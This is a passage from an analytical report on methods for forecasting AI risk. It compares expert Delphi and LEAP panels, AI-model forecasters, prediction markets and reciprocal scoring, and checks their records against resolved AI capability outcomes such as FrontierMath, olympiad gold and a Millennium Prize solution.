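The modellers reply that experts find narrow questions easier and that older research on elicitation supports breaking a question into parts. Even on a narrow question, experts often have different situations in mind, and this would be worse if they had to picture all ransomware attacks at once. A breakdown also shows defenders which step of an attack AI helps most. But the modellers accept that the benefit of easier questions may be lost when they multiply the answers, and that assuming independence is a limitation.

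Arithmetic supports the critic's worry. If ten factors are each 20% too high, their product is 6.2 times too high. If each is instead off by 20% in a random direction, the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.8. Experts who overrate AI will probably overrate it on most factors, so their errors will cancel less than random ones would. But these experts will also overrate the total if asked for it directly, and a single number gives others much less to correct.

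If a panel estimated next year's losses from a common type of crime both directly and by breaking them into parts, researchers could tell within about a year which estimate was closer.

### Delphi estimates for 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* covers a much wider range of risks in less depth. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm that is hard to quantify, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

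The table gives the panel's average probability of a catastrophe from four of the risks. The brackets show the 95% confidence interval for that average.

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic safety measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (17% to 26%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15% to 28%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12% to 25%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% (12% to 22%) | 7% |

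The confidence intervals show how far the average might move with a different sample of similar experts. They don't measure how much the experts disagreed or whether experts of this kind tend to be right. The organisers describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

The organisers chose specialists over proven forecasters because comparing 24 risks takes detailed knowledge. Each expert rated the probability of harm only for risks they claimed to know about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. This keeps out uninformed guesses, but people who choose to study a danger may well think it more serious than their colleagues do. The organisers acknowledge this and add that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may already be unusually worried. Of the experts whose invitations could be tracked, 20% completed the survey.

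In later rounds, experts saw their previous answers already filled in. This saved time in a very long survey but also made it easy to leave answers unchanged. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

The second column is harder to interpret than the first because the survey specified only that governments and companies would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The organisers feared that a more detailed description would anchor the experts. One expert may therefore have pictured a modest reporting rule and another a strict licensing system. The lower probabilities show that experts think safety measures would help, but not which measures or how strong they would need to be.

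Adding up the probabilities would also be wrong because the risks overlap. For example, an AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The survey did not include a question about how likely it is that at least one of the 24 catastrophes will happen.

### LEAP's forecasts

LEAP differs from the Delphi study mainly in asking the same people to forecast every month. Many of its questions concern ordinary effects of AI that someone will eventually measure. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected AI to use 7% of US electricity and assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030. As these forecasts resolve, they provide a record of the panel members' accuracy, which the Delphi study lacks.

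The organisers use answers from one survey to write questions for the next. In the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, a team member explains that panelists first listed AI's cognitive limitations in their own words. The team then turned the most common answers into a forecasting question for the following survey. This makes the organisers' own ideas less likely to limit the answers than if they wrote every option themselves.

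LEAP also repeats questions to see how opinions change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes LEAP's eighth survey, the first to do this, in which panelists updated their 2025 forecasts of AI's effect on society by 2040. A panel that meets only once can't show whether its members respond sensibly to new evidence.

LEAP was not set up mainly to study disasters. The same team member says the institute usually studies risks in separate projects, so that it can recruit people who know the particular risk well. The ninth survey, from May and June 2026, was an exception. Experts estimated how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute reports their median answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant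 in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress | No scenario given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

The institute says rapid progress raises the risk about fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Experts who gave their reasons said that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Some doubted that a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, because smaller disasters would prompt governments to act first.

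The same survey shows how much can depend on one word in a question. Experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This didn't count, because the question covered only "initial" release and Anthropic had already released both models. Someone who read only the headline figure might have thought it did.

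Experts also forecast the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2026, they expected $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. Questions like this could serve as calibration questions for the catastrophe forecasts, but they would need changes first, because a forecast that depends on a scenario for 2030 can't be resolved until 2030, and Cooke's method needs a range from each expert.

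### Why two panels can be ten times apart

LEAP's experts gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, while the Delphi panel gave 21.5% by 2030 for dangerous capabilities alone. The two groups answered very different questions, so the gap between these numbers doesn't mean that one group was ten times as worried as the other.

| | LEAP | Delphi study |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths needed | More than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million | More than 1 million |
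| Other ways to qualify | None | $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to democracy, rights and so on |
| Deadline | 2050 | 2030 |
| What the figure covers | AI catastrophes of any kind | One type of risk |
| Summary | Median | Mean |

The difference in thresholds explains much of the gap. A cyberattack that did $150 billion in damage and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study but would fall far short of LEAP's threshold. The Delphi's organisers point out that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of about 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. LEAP's 0.3% for the same year falls within that range.

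But the threshold can't explain everything. LEAP's experts also gave a 62% chance of a much smaller event by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage. They gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031. This event requires far fewer deaths than the Delphi's catastrophe and the same financial loss, and it has slightly more time to happen, so its probability should be higher. Instead, it is lower than the Delphi's figure for dangerous capabilities, just one of the 24 risks.

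Part of the remaining difference may arise because LEAP asked about a single event, while the Delphi study asked about harm over five years. The Delphi study's list also includes risks that build up gradually, such as inequality and environmental damage. At the 2025 rate, five years of cybercrime would cause $105 billion in losses reported to the FBI alone. AI would cause only part of that, but an expert who adds up losses in this way could easily reach $100 billion without imagining any one disaster that large.

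The choice between mean and median may matter just as much. Suppose seven experts give a risk 1% and three give it 60%. The median is 1%, but the mean is 18.7%. When people are as sharply divided as they are on AI risk, a worried minority can raise the mean considerably without changing the median. Both are valid summaries, but readers need the full spread of answers to see how much the experts disagreed.

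Another difference is that the Delphi's experts specialise in AI risks and rated the ones they knew best, while LEAP's come from industry, academia and policy more generally. Finding out how much each difference contributes would require asking both groups the same question. Recalculating the Delphi's figures as medians would be an easy first step, since its data are public.

### AI models as panellists

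Much of the interest in replacing human experts comes from how much work elicitation requires of them. In the cyber study, each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates for a single scenario, and nine scenarios would have required many hundreds. Murray and colleagues instead gave the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds and had it answer as each of them. A second round usually improves a human panel's estimates, but showing the simulated experts each other's answers and asking again hardly changed the quality of theirs, so the researchers used only one round.

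The researchers compared the simulated experts with the nine real ones on the ransomware scenario. Their estimates of the chance of success at each step were within 6% on average and never more than 15% apart. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates to get total risk widened the gap, and in some cases the human panel's increase in total risk was more than ten times as large as the simulated panel's. Some of the simulated experts' estimates also fell when the AI model in the question became more capable, which makes no sense, because the more capable model could do everything the weaker one could.

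This matters for the other eight scenarios, which have no human estimates. In two of them, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the simulated experts' answers implied that the AI of 2025 made attacks less harmful. The stated reason was that AI tools can mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates without AI. Cutting off the long upper end of a range lowers its average, so the predicted fall in risk may be partly an artifact of how the model expressed uncertainty.

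Agreement with a human panel is also a limited test of simulated experts. If the nine experts were wrong, a simulation that matched them perfectly would be wrong too. Testing both simulated and human experts on questions with known answers would be more informative.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) asks AI models for their own forecasts instead of having them imitate experts. Every week, four leading models search the web, read what they find, and submit probabilities with a short explanation and their main sources. The table sets the dashboard's medians from 10 September 2026 beside LEAP's, for a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population:

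| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe, AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| AI-caused catastrophe, LEAP experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, AI models | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

For 2050, LEAP's experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 4.2%. Subtracting the AI figures leaves about 2.5% for the models and 2.2% for the experts. These remainders are rough because medians don't subtract exactly, but they suggest that the two groups' estimates are similar for pandemics, wars and other causes, and differ mainly for AI.

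The two surveys were worded slightly differently, and the experts answered about three months earlier, but neither seems enough to explain a threefold difference. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the four models' own forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5), slightly below the human experts' forecast, to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). Since the median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, the three models other than Opus 5 must all have given at least 4.5%.

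Agreement among three models is weaker evidence than agreement among three people who worked separately. All four models come from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, and models from the same company probably share much of their training. They can also read the same web pages, including LEAP's published results. Adding more similar models to the panel would do little to fix this.

The dashboard covers many outcomes and deadlines, repeats every forecast weekly, and tests how each forecast would change if AI improved faster than expected. This workload would exhaust a human panel. For the test, each model predicted the top score six months ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Assuming a score at the 75th percentile of its own prediction raised a model's forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of about 1.4, which would take the median forecast from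 0.47% to nearly 0.7%.

The institute takes the models seriously mainly because of their record on ForecastBench, its benchmark of forecasting questions, where an AI model matched superforecasters in July 2026. Good Judgment Inc objects that the benchmark's human baseline was frozen in 2024. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection is reasonable because the result compares a new AI model with what superforecasters could do two years earlier, and professional forecasters can now use AI models themselves. The result is still strong evidence that AI models belong on a panel, since few human specialists would match superforecasters of any year on such questions.

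The models' parity with experts on resolved questions doesn't show that a model's 6% for 2050 is any better than an expert's 2%. It does suggest a way to improve on an unweighted median, which currently counts Opus 5's 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra's 7.5% equally. A human panel can answer perhaps 20 questions a day, but an AI model can answer hundreds of calibration questions without fatigue, enough to start checking even its 1% forecasts. An analyst could then weight the models by their scores.

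## How panels, crowds and markets have done on AI questions

Enough forecasts about AI have now resolved to compare specialists, superforecasters, crowds and markets. Most of these forecasts are about what AI models can do, and most of the large errors were underestimates of how fast AI would improve.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in subjects such as AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants forecast alone, then discussed the questions and revised their answers, first with others of their own type and then in mixed groups. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers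 rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The tournament was therefore a structured elicitation similar to the IDEA protocol, but the institute took the median of the answers instead of weighting people by their scores.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to what happened on four AI questions.

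| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four results are not independent, because all of them stem from AI improving faster than expected. If they were independent, these probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. Any one result alone favours the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

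The experts' lead on AI questions may also owe less to knowledge than it seems. For 2024, the median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected more technical progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. An analyst weighting the two groups by past accuracy would therefore have favoured experts if using the AI questions and superforecasters if using the climate questions.

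Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

However, individual participants didn't beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which made some of them easy for these rules. Still, extending a trend takes almost no effort, so an organiser should do that first and use the panel mainly for questions that have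 no trend or where there is reason to think the trend will break.

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran a smaller contest on AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt's own forecasts were the best calibrated, while superforecasters on Hypermind underestimated progress the most. The contest produced too few benchmark scores to rank the platforms, but together with the tournament it suggests that a record of accuracy in geopolitics is weak evidence of accuracy about AI progress.

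### LEAP forecasts that AI has overtaken

AI has already passed several levels that LEAP's experts expected it to reach by the end of 2026 or 2030. The forecasts below come from Murphy and colleagues, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and the institute's report on the panel's eighth survey. The FrontierMath result comes from a panel member's review, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

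| Measure | Median expert's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured in human working time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |

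The programming result is less dramatic than it looks in percentages. A commenter on the institute's post points out that the test had 15 hard problems, so a score of 33% means OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved only one, but between them they had solved three different problems.

A list of forecasts that AI has already overtaken also exaggerates the panel's bias, because only forecasts that were too low can be proven wrong before their deadlines. If an expert expects AI to reach some score in 2030 and it does so in 2026, the error is clear immediately, but if AI is on course to reach it in 2035, nobody can be sure of the error until 2030. A fair count has to wait for the deadlines, but the FrontierMath forecast will still be too low, because only 23% of the experts expected a score of at least 90% by 2030 and AI passed that level about four years early.

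The forecasts of task length show how an ordinary extrapolation can fail and how a panel's forecasts can become outdated while the survey is still open. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. Reaching 3.4 hours by the end of December would mean doubling about every seven months, which is already fast. But the Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

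Todd gives two reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would continue, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated how progress speeds up when a figure doubles at a steady rate, so that going from 10% to 20% takes no longer than going from 2% to 4%.

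Superforecasters also underestimated revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic. They expected the two companies to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it reached $100 billion by July. But most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

In Todd's review, the leaders of AI companies predicted AI progress surprisingly well. Todd estimates that what they predicted for the next six months took roughly six to eighteen months. LEAP's median expert expected much slower progress than these leaders did. The comparison is loose because public statements rarely come with probabilities or exact conditions. Even so, the leaders' record is a reason to include company staff on a panel despite their stake in the answer.

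### A self-selected crowd

In a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, 421 people forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. The site recruited them mostly through its newsletter and social media. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, describes the respondents as fairly junior. About three quarters had some experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

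| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking exercises | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, annualised | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

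Some of the starting figures were already old, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-Bench score to 71.7% around the time of the survey. Months later, Todd predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of LEAP's panellists expected. A crowd of volunteers had therefore made a better FrontierMath forecast than LEAP's panel of selected experts, despite having less information.

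Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 were at least as accurate as those who expected them sooner. This counts against the explanation that enthusiasts always expect fast progress and happened to be right in 2025. The enthusiasts' advantage may have come from following AI closely, which is easier to test for than general eminence when recruiting a panel. But that can't fully explain their results, because their revenue forecasts were far too low.

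Part of the revenue error came from the survey's briefing. Its starting figure of $4.7 billion used an August 2024 number for OpenAI, and by the end of that year OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the briefing's figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the old figure accounts for roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from revenue growing 4.8 times in a year instead of 3.4.

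LEAP had a similar problem. It told panellists that generative AI assisted with 2% of US working hours, but Murphy and colleagues report that a later version of the source implied about 4%. An error in the briefing affects everyone on a panel, so averaging more answers won't remove it.

### Forecasts of olympiad gold

A fair comparison between methods needs forecasts of the same event made at about the same time. The best early example is whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the mathematics olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025, which it did in July of that year.

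In early 2022, the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky published their probabilities in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, and a reader opened a Manifold market on the same question. The tournament's participants answered later that year.

| Forecast made in 2022 | Chance of gold by 2025 | Brier score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, after an early trade | 40% | 0.36 |
| Yudkowsky | At least 16% | 0.71 or lower |
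| Tournament experts | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |

The market did best, but this is weak evidence that its traders knew more. One person had just pushed the price down from 58% to 40%, and complained that the bet would tie up play money for years. Such markets often open at 50%, so a price near there after a few trades may mostly reflect the starting point. Any method that gives middling answers to everything will look accurate when something surprising happens. Judging it fairly also means checking the surprising things that didn't happen just as carefully.

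By 2025, some forecasts drew many more participants. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* had 294 traders, some of whom mentioned prices of about 70% and later 63% in the comments. By 1 July, less than three weeks before the result, the price had fallen to 44%. Traders had cited a study in which AI models struggled with hard programming problems, and a remark by the mathematician Terence Tao that one trader took as a possible sign of inside information.

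Metaculus forecasters also became slightly more pessimistic. In February 2025, the median date in Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was April 2026. By July it was June 2026, according to Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023), which also shows a median of January 2026 for a publicly available language model. A gold medal for a private model wouldn't have counted on either question, so these dates weren't necessarily wrong. Whether private models counted may also explain why one Manifold trader saw real-money markets at 30% when Manifold was at 70%, since another trader thought the real-money contracts required an open-source model.

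### Forecasts of a Millennium Prize solution

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems. Mathematicians had solved only one by September 2026, when OpenAI's agents solved another, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours.

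Specialists in AI expected this to take much longer than it did. In December 2024, a survey asked over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind. Todd gives their median answer as about 2054. A month later, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median of December 2033. It also required AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so the gap would have been larger than 20 years if the wording had been the same. The Metaculus median was much closer to the actual date, although only 14 people had made a forecast.

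More forecasts are available for 2030. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025, provides the expert figure. Manifold had three play-money markets in July 2025. *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* was fairly large, with 173 traders. The other two were small and were both titled *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*. The real-money exchange Kalshi had a contract on the award of a prize, which appears in Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*.

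| Forecast | Date | What has to happen | Chance by about 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | August to September 2025 | AI solves a problem or substantially assists | 20% |
| Metaculus | January 2025 | AI solves one independently, in a peer-reviewed journal | 39% |
| Metaculus | June 2026 | Same | 27% |
| Manifold, 173 traders | July 2025 | AI solves a problem | 31% |
| Manifold, 46 traders | July 2025 | AI solves one without human insights, dated by the peer-reviewed paper | 55% |
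| Manifold, 53 traders | July 2025 | Same, but dated by the first preprint | 31% |
| Kalshi | June 2026 | The Clay Mathematics Institute awards a prize for anyone's solution | 38% |

LEAP's experts gave the lowest figure, even though theirs was the only question that counted substantial assistance from AI. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Some panellists seem to have had a harder event in mind. Many who gave low forecasts pointed out that at least two years must pass between publication and a prize, which they thought made 2027 and 2030 almost impossible. But even if all of them had been forecasting an award, 20% would still be well below Kalshi's later price of 38%.

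The two small Manifold markets show how little a thin price can mean. The one at 31% should have had the higher price, because a preprint comes out before a peer-reviewed paper. It would also be cancelled if AI hadn't solved a problem by 2051, so its price assumed that AI would succeed by then. In October 2025, Manifold's *Will Artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2050?* put the chance of success at 84%. Removing the assumption gives

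0.31 × 0.84 = 26%

The real disagreement was therefore between 55% and about 26% for nearly the same event in the same month. Even the market with 173 traders was unstable. Its price on Manifold was 31% at one point in July 2025 and 50% at another.

The methods agreed much more closely about 2040. LEAP's experts gave 60%. The second small Manifold market gave 82%, or about 69% after the same correction. Metaculus implied a figure between 50% and 75%. The methods disagreed mostly about whether AI would succeed quickly, and all of them underestimated how fast it would.

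None of the forecasts gave much warning as the date approached. On Metaculus, the chance of a solution before 2030 fell from 39% in January 2025 to 27% in June 2026, although so few people took part that one or two newcomers could explain the change. Manifold's *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI* rose only from 24% in April 2025 to 27% in May 2026, when Manifold showed 117 traders. Its deadline was unclear, because the title said the end of 2028 but the market was due to close at the end of 2027. On either reading, the market was higher than LEAP's expert panel, which had given 10% by 2027.

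Thin, long-dated markets tend to overprice unlikely events, which would have moved their prices toward the right answer here. Their higher prices on a surprising event therefore don't prove that the traders had better information. Inside information can't have helped much if the agents needed only 88 hours, because employees would have had only days to trade on the discovery and couldn't have known the outcome earlier.

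The panel's individual answers contained more information than its median. A quarter of LEAP's experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Many of the optimists cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. The statement turned out to be good evidence about the timing, although a different company solved one first. If the same optimists also did better on FrontierMath and programming, performance weighting would have moved the panel toward the right answer. The Forecasting Research Institute says it wants to identify the most accurate panellists and see their views on other questions, which would be a step toward testing this.

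The solution doesn't automatically settle the bets. According to Daily Baltic, OpenAI has said it won't seek the prize, and several mathematicians coordinated the agents without contributing as subject experts. A strict judge might ask whether the agents worked independently. Kalshi's rules require a "positive proof" and exclude a counterexample or disproof, but OpenAI's proof shows that the equations can break down. Even if the Clay Mathematics Institute treats this as a complete solution, traders could still argue about the contract.

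Kalshi's prices also suggest that some traders had overlooked the two-year wait. In June 2026, traders put the chance of an award before 2028 at 13%, although this would have required a solution published by the end of 2025. They put the chance of an award before 2029 at 33%, which implied at least a one-in-three chance that somebody would publish a solution by the end of 2026. That estimate looks far-sighted now, but traders who misunderstood the rules may have reached it by accident.

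### From capabilities to harm

Forecasts of what AI can do aren't enough to estimate the probability of a disaster. The AI Digest survey came closer by asking whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. On the 0-to-1 Brier scale, these forecasts averaged 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to show much about the crowd's skill, and a company's rating of its own model doesn't measure actual harm.

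The reasoning behind the 30% forecast was only partly sound. A model could meet OpenAI's definition either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with basic training. Many respondents argued that models wouldn't produce truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they also doubted that models could help people with basic training, and GPT-5.2 seems to have met that condition.

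Epoch AI notes that the result fits a 2025 study of biological risk, in which superforecasters and biology experts both greatly underestimated what AI models could do. Knowing virology evidently wasn't enough to predict how good the models would be at it. A panel on this risk needs both biologists and people who follow AI models closely.

Forecasters have also overestimated some changes. The AI Digest's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025, but the figure was about 0.6%. Some had expected worries about jobs and safety to spread much faster. Because forecasters have erred in both directions, it is hard to correct a disaster forecast by simply raising it.

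A panel can forecast harm separately for slow and rapid progress, as LEAP's experts did. A reader who thinks the panel has underestimated the speed of progress can then put more weight on its forecast of harm under rapid progress. But the results on benchmarks and mathematics test only the forecasts of speed, so they can't show whether that forecast of harm is right.

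## Judging forecasts that resolve late or never

LEAP's experts gave a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the AI models on the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard gave 12.3%. Nobody can score either forecast in time to use it. Even in 2100, the outcome may be weak evidence of which was better. If no catastrophe has happened, that result will favour the experts by only 1.08 to 1, because they gave it a 95% chance and the models gave it 87.7%. A market price would be just as hard to check, and it would also include a discount for the wait.

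Researchers have proposed several ways to judge or improve such forecasts without waiting for the answer.

### Scores on near-term questions

An analyst can score people on proxy questions, which resemble the long-run question but resolve soon, and then trust the best scorers on the long-run one. Cooke's calibration questions work this way. The method assumes that people who are more accurate on short-run questions are also more accurate on long-run ones.

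The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Weighting participants by accuracy would therefore hardly change the group's estimates of these risks, so the scores are not yet a reason to trust the worried participants over the unworried ones, or the reverse. It is still unknown whether the accurate forecasters will also do better in the long run.

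The test was also too weak to rule out a link between skill and worry. *The forecasting proficiency test*, a post by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, says it takes about 100 questions to tell skill from luck. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be significant. If only a third of the variation in accuracy scores came from skill, a true correlation of 0.25 between skill and worry would appear as about 0.14, and the test would miss it more than half the time.

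The choice of proxy questions also matters, because the experts did better on the tournament's AI questions and the superforecasters did better on its climate questions. The experts were also more worried about AI (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*), so the choice could determine which group's view of the risk gets more weight.

Participants also had four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other, but neither side changed the other's views much. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, which will show who forecasts well over eight years. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

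### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring judges forecasts against other people's forecasts when the outcome isn't known. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues divide forecasters with good records into two groups that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more for being closer to it.

This can reward honesty because a forecaster who expects the other group to be careful and unbiased has no better guide to its answer than their own best estimate. In the paper's model, forecasters care about both the truth and the prize:

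best answer = (*a* × own estimate of the truth + *b* × expected answer of the others) / (*a* + *b*)

where *a* is how much the forecaster cares about the truth and *b* is the size of the prize. If the forecaster expects the others to reach the same estimate, the formula gives that estimate whatever the prize.

Forecasters could also win prizes by agreeing on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all answer zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each person wins only by matching the others, so once they agree on any of these answers, nobody gains by being the only one to change. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious work, the others can win only by doing it too.

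Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities for 30 June 2021, such as the oil price and the temperature in New York. They randomly assigned people to be scored against the true answers, scored against a panel of superforecasters, or not scored at all. The table gives each group's typical error relative to the unscored group's average, in standard deviations. Lower numbers are better.

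| Group | Error of best guesses | Error of all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Scored against the true answers | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Not scored | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring worked as well as ordinary scoring for best guesses and slightly worse for the percentiles, which matter more for rare disasters. But the experiment made honesty easier than it would be on a question about 2100, because the superforecasters expected a prize for being close to the truth. That gave the people predicting their answers good reason to look for the truth as well. Both groups would be predicting each other on a question that never resolves.

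A second study came closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how many lives 13 policies would save. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020. Their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. In fact, about 379,000 people died in 2020 and nearly 317,000 more by late September 2021. Forecasters who share a mistaken assumption can predict each other well and still be wrong, and their scores won't show the error.

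The incentive to be honest also weakens when forecasters know that others disagree. LEAP's experts and superforecasters both gave about a 20% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. Suppose an expert believed 60%, expected the other group to say 20%, and cared three times as much about the prize as about the truth. The formula gives

(1 × 60% + 3 × 20%) / 4 = 30%

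The expert would have had to give up some of the prize to report 60%, even though OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. In the COVID-19 study, seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a follow-up survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, and they estimated the average difference at 15%.

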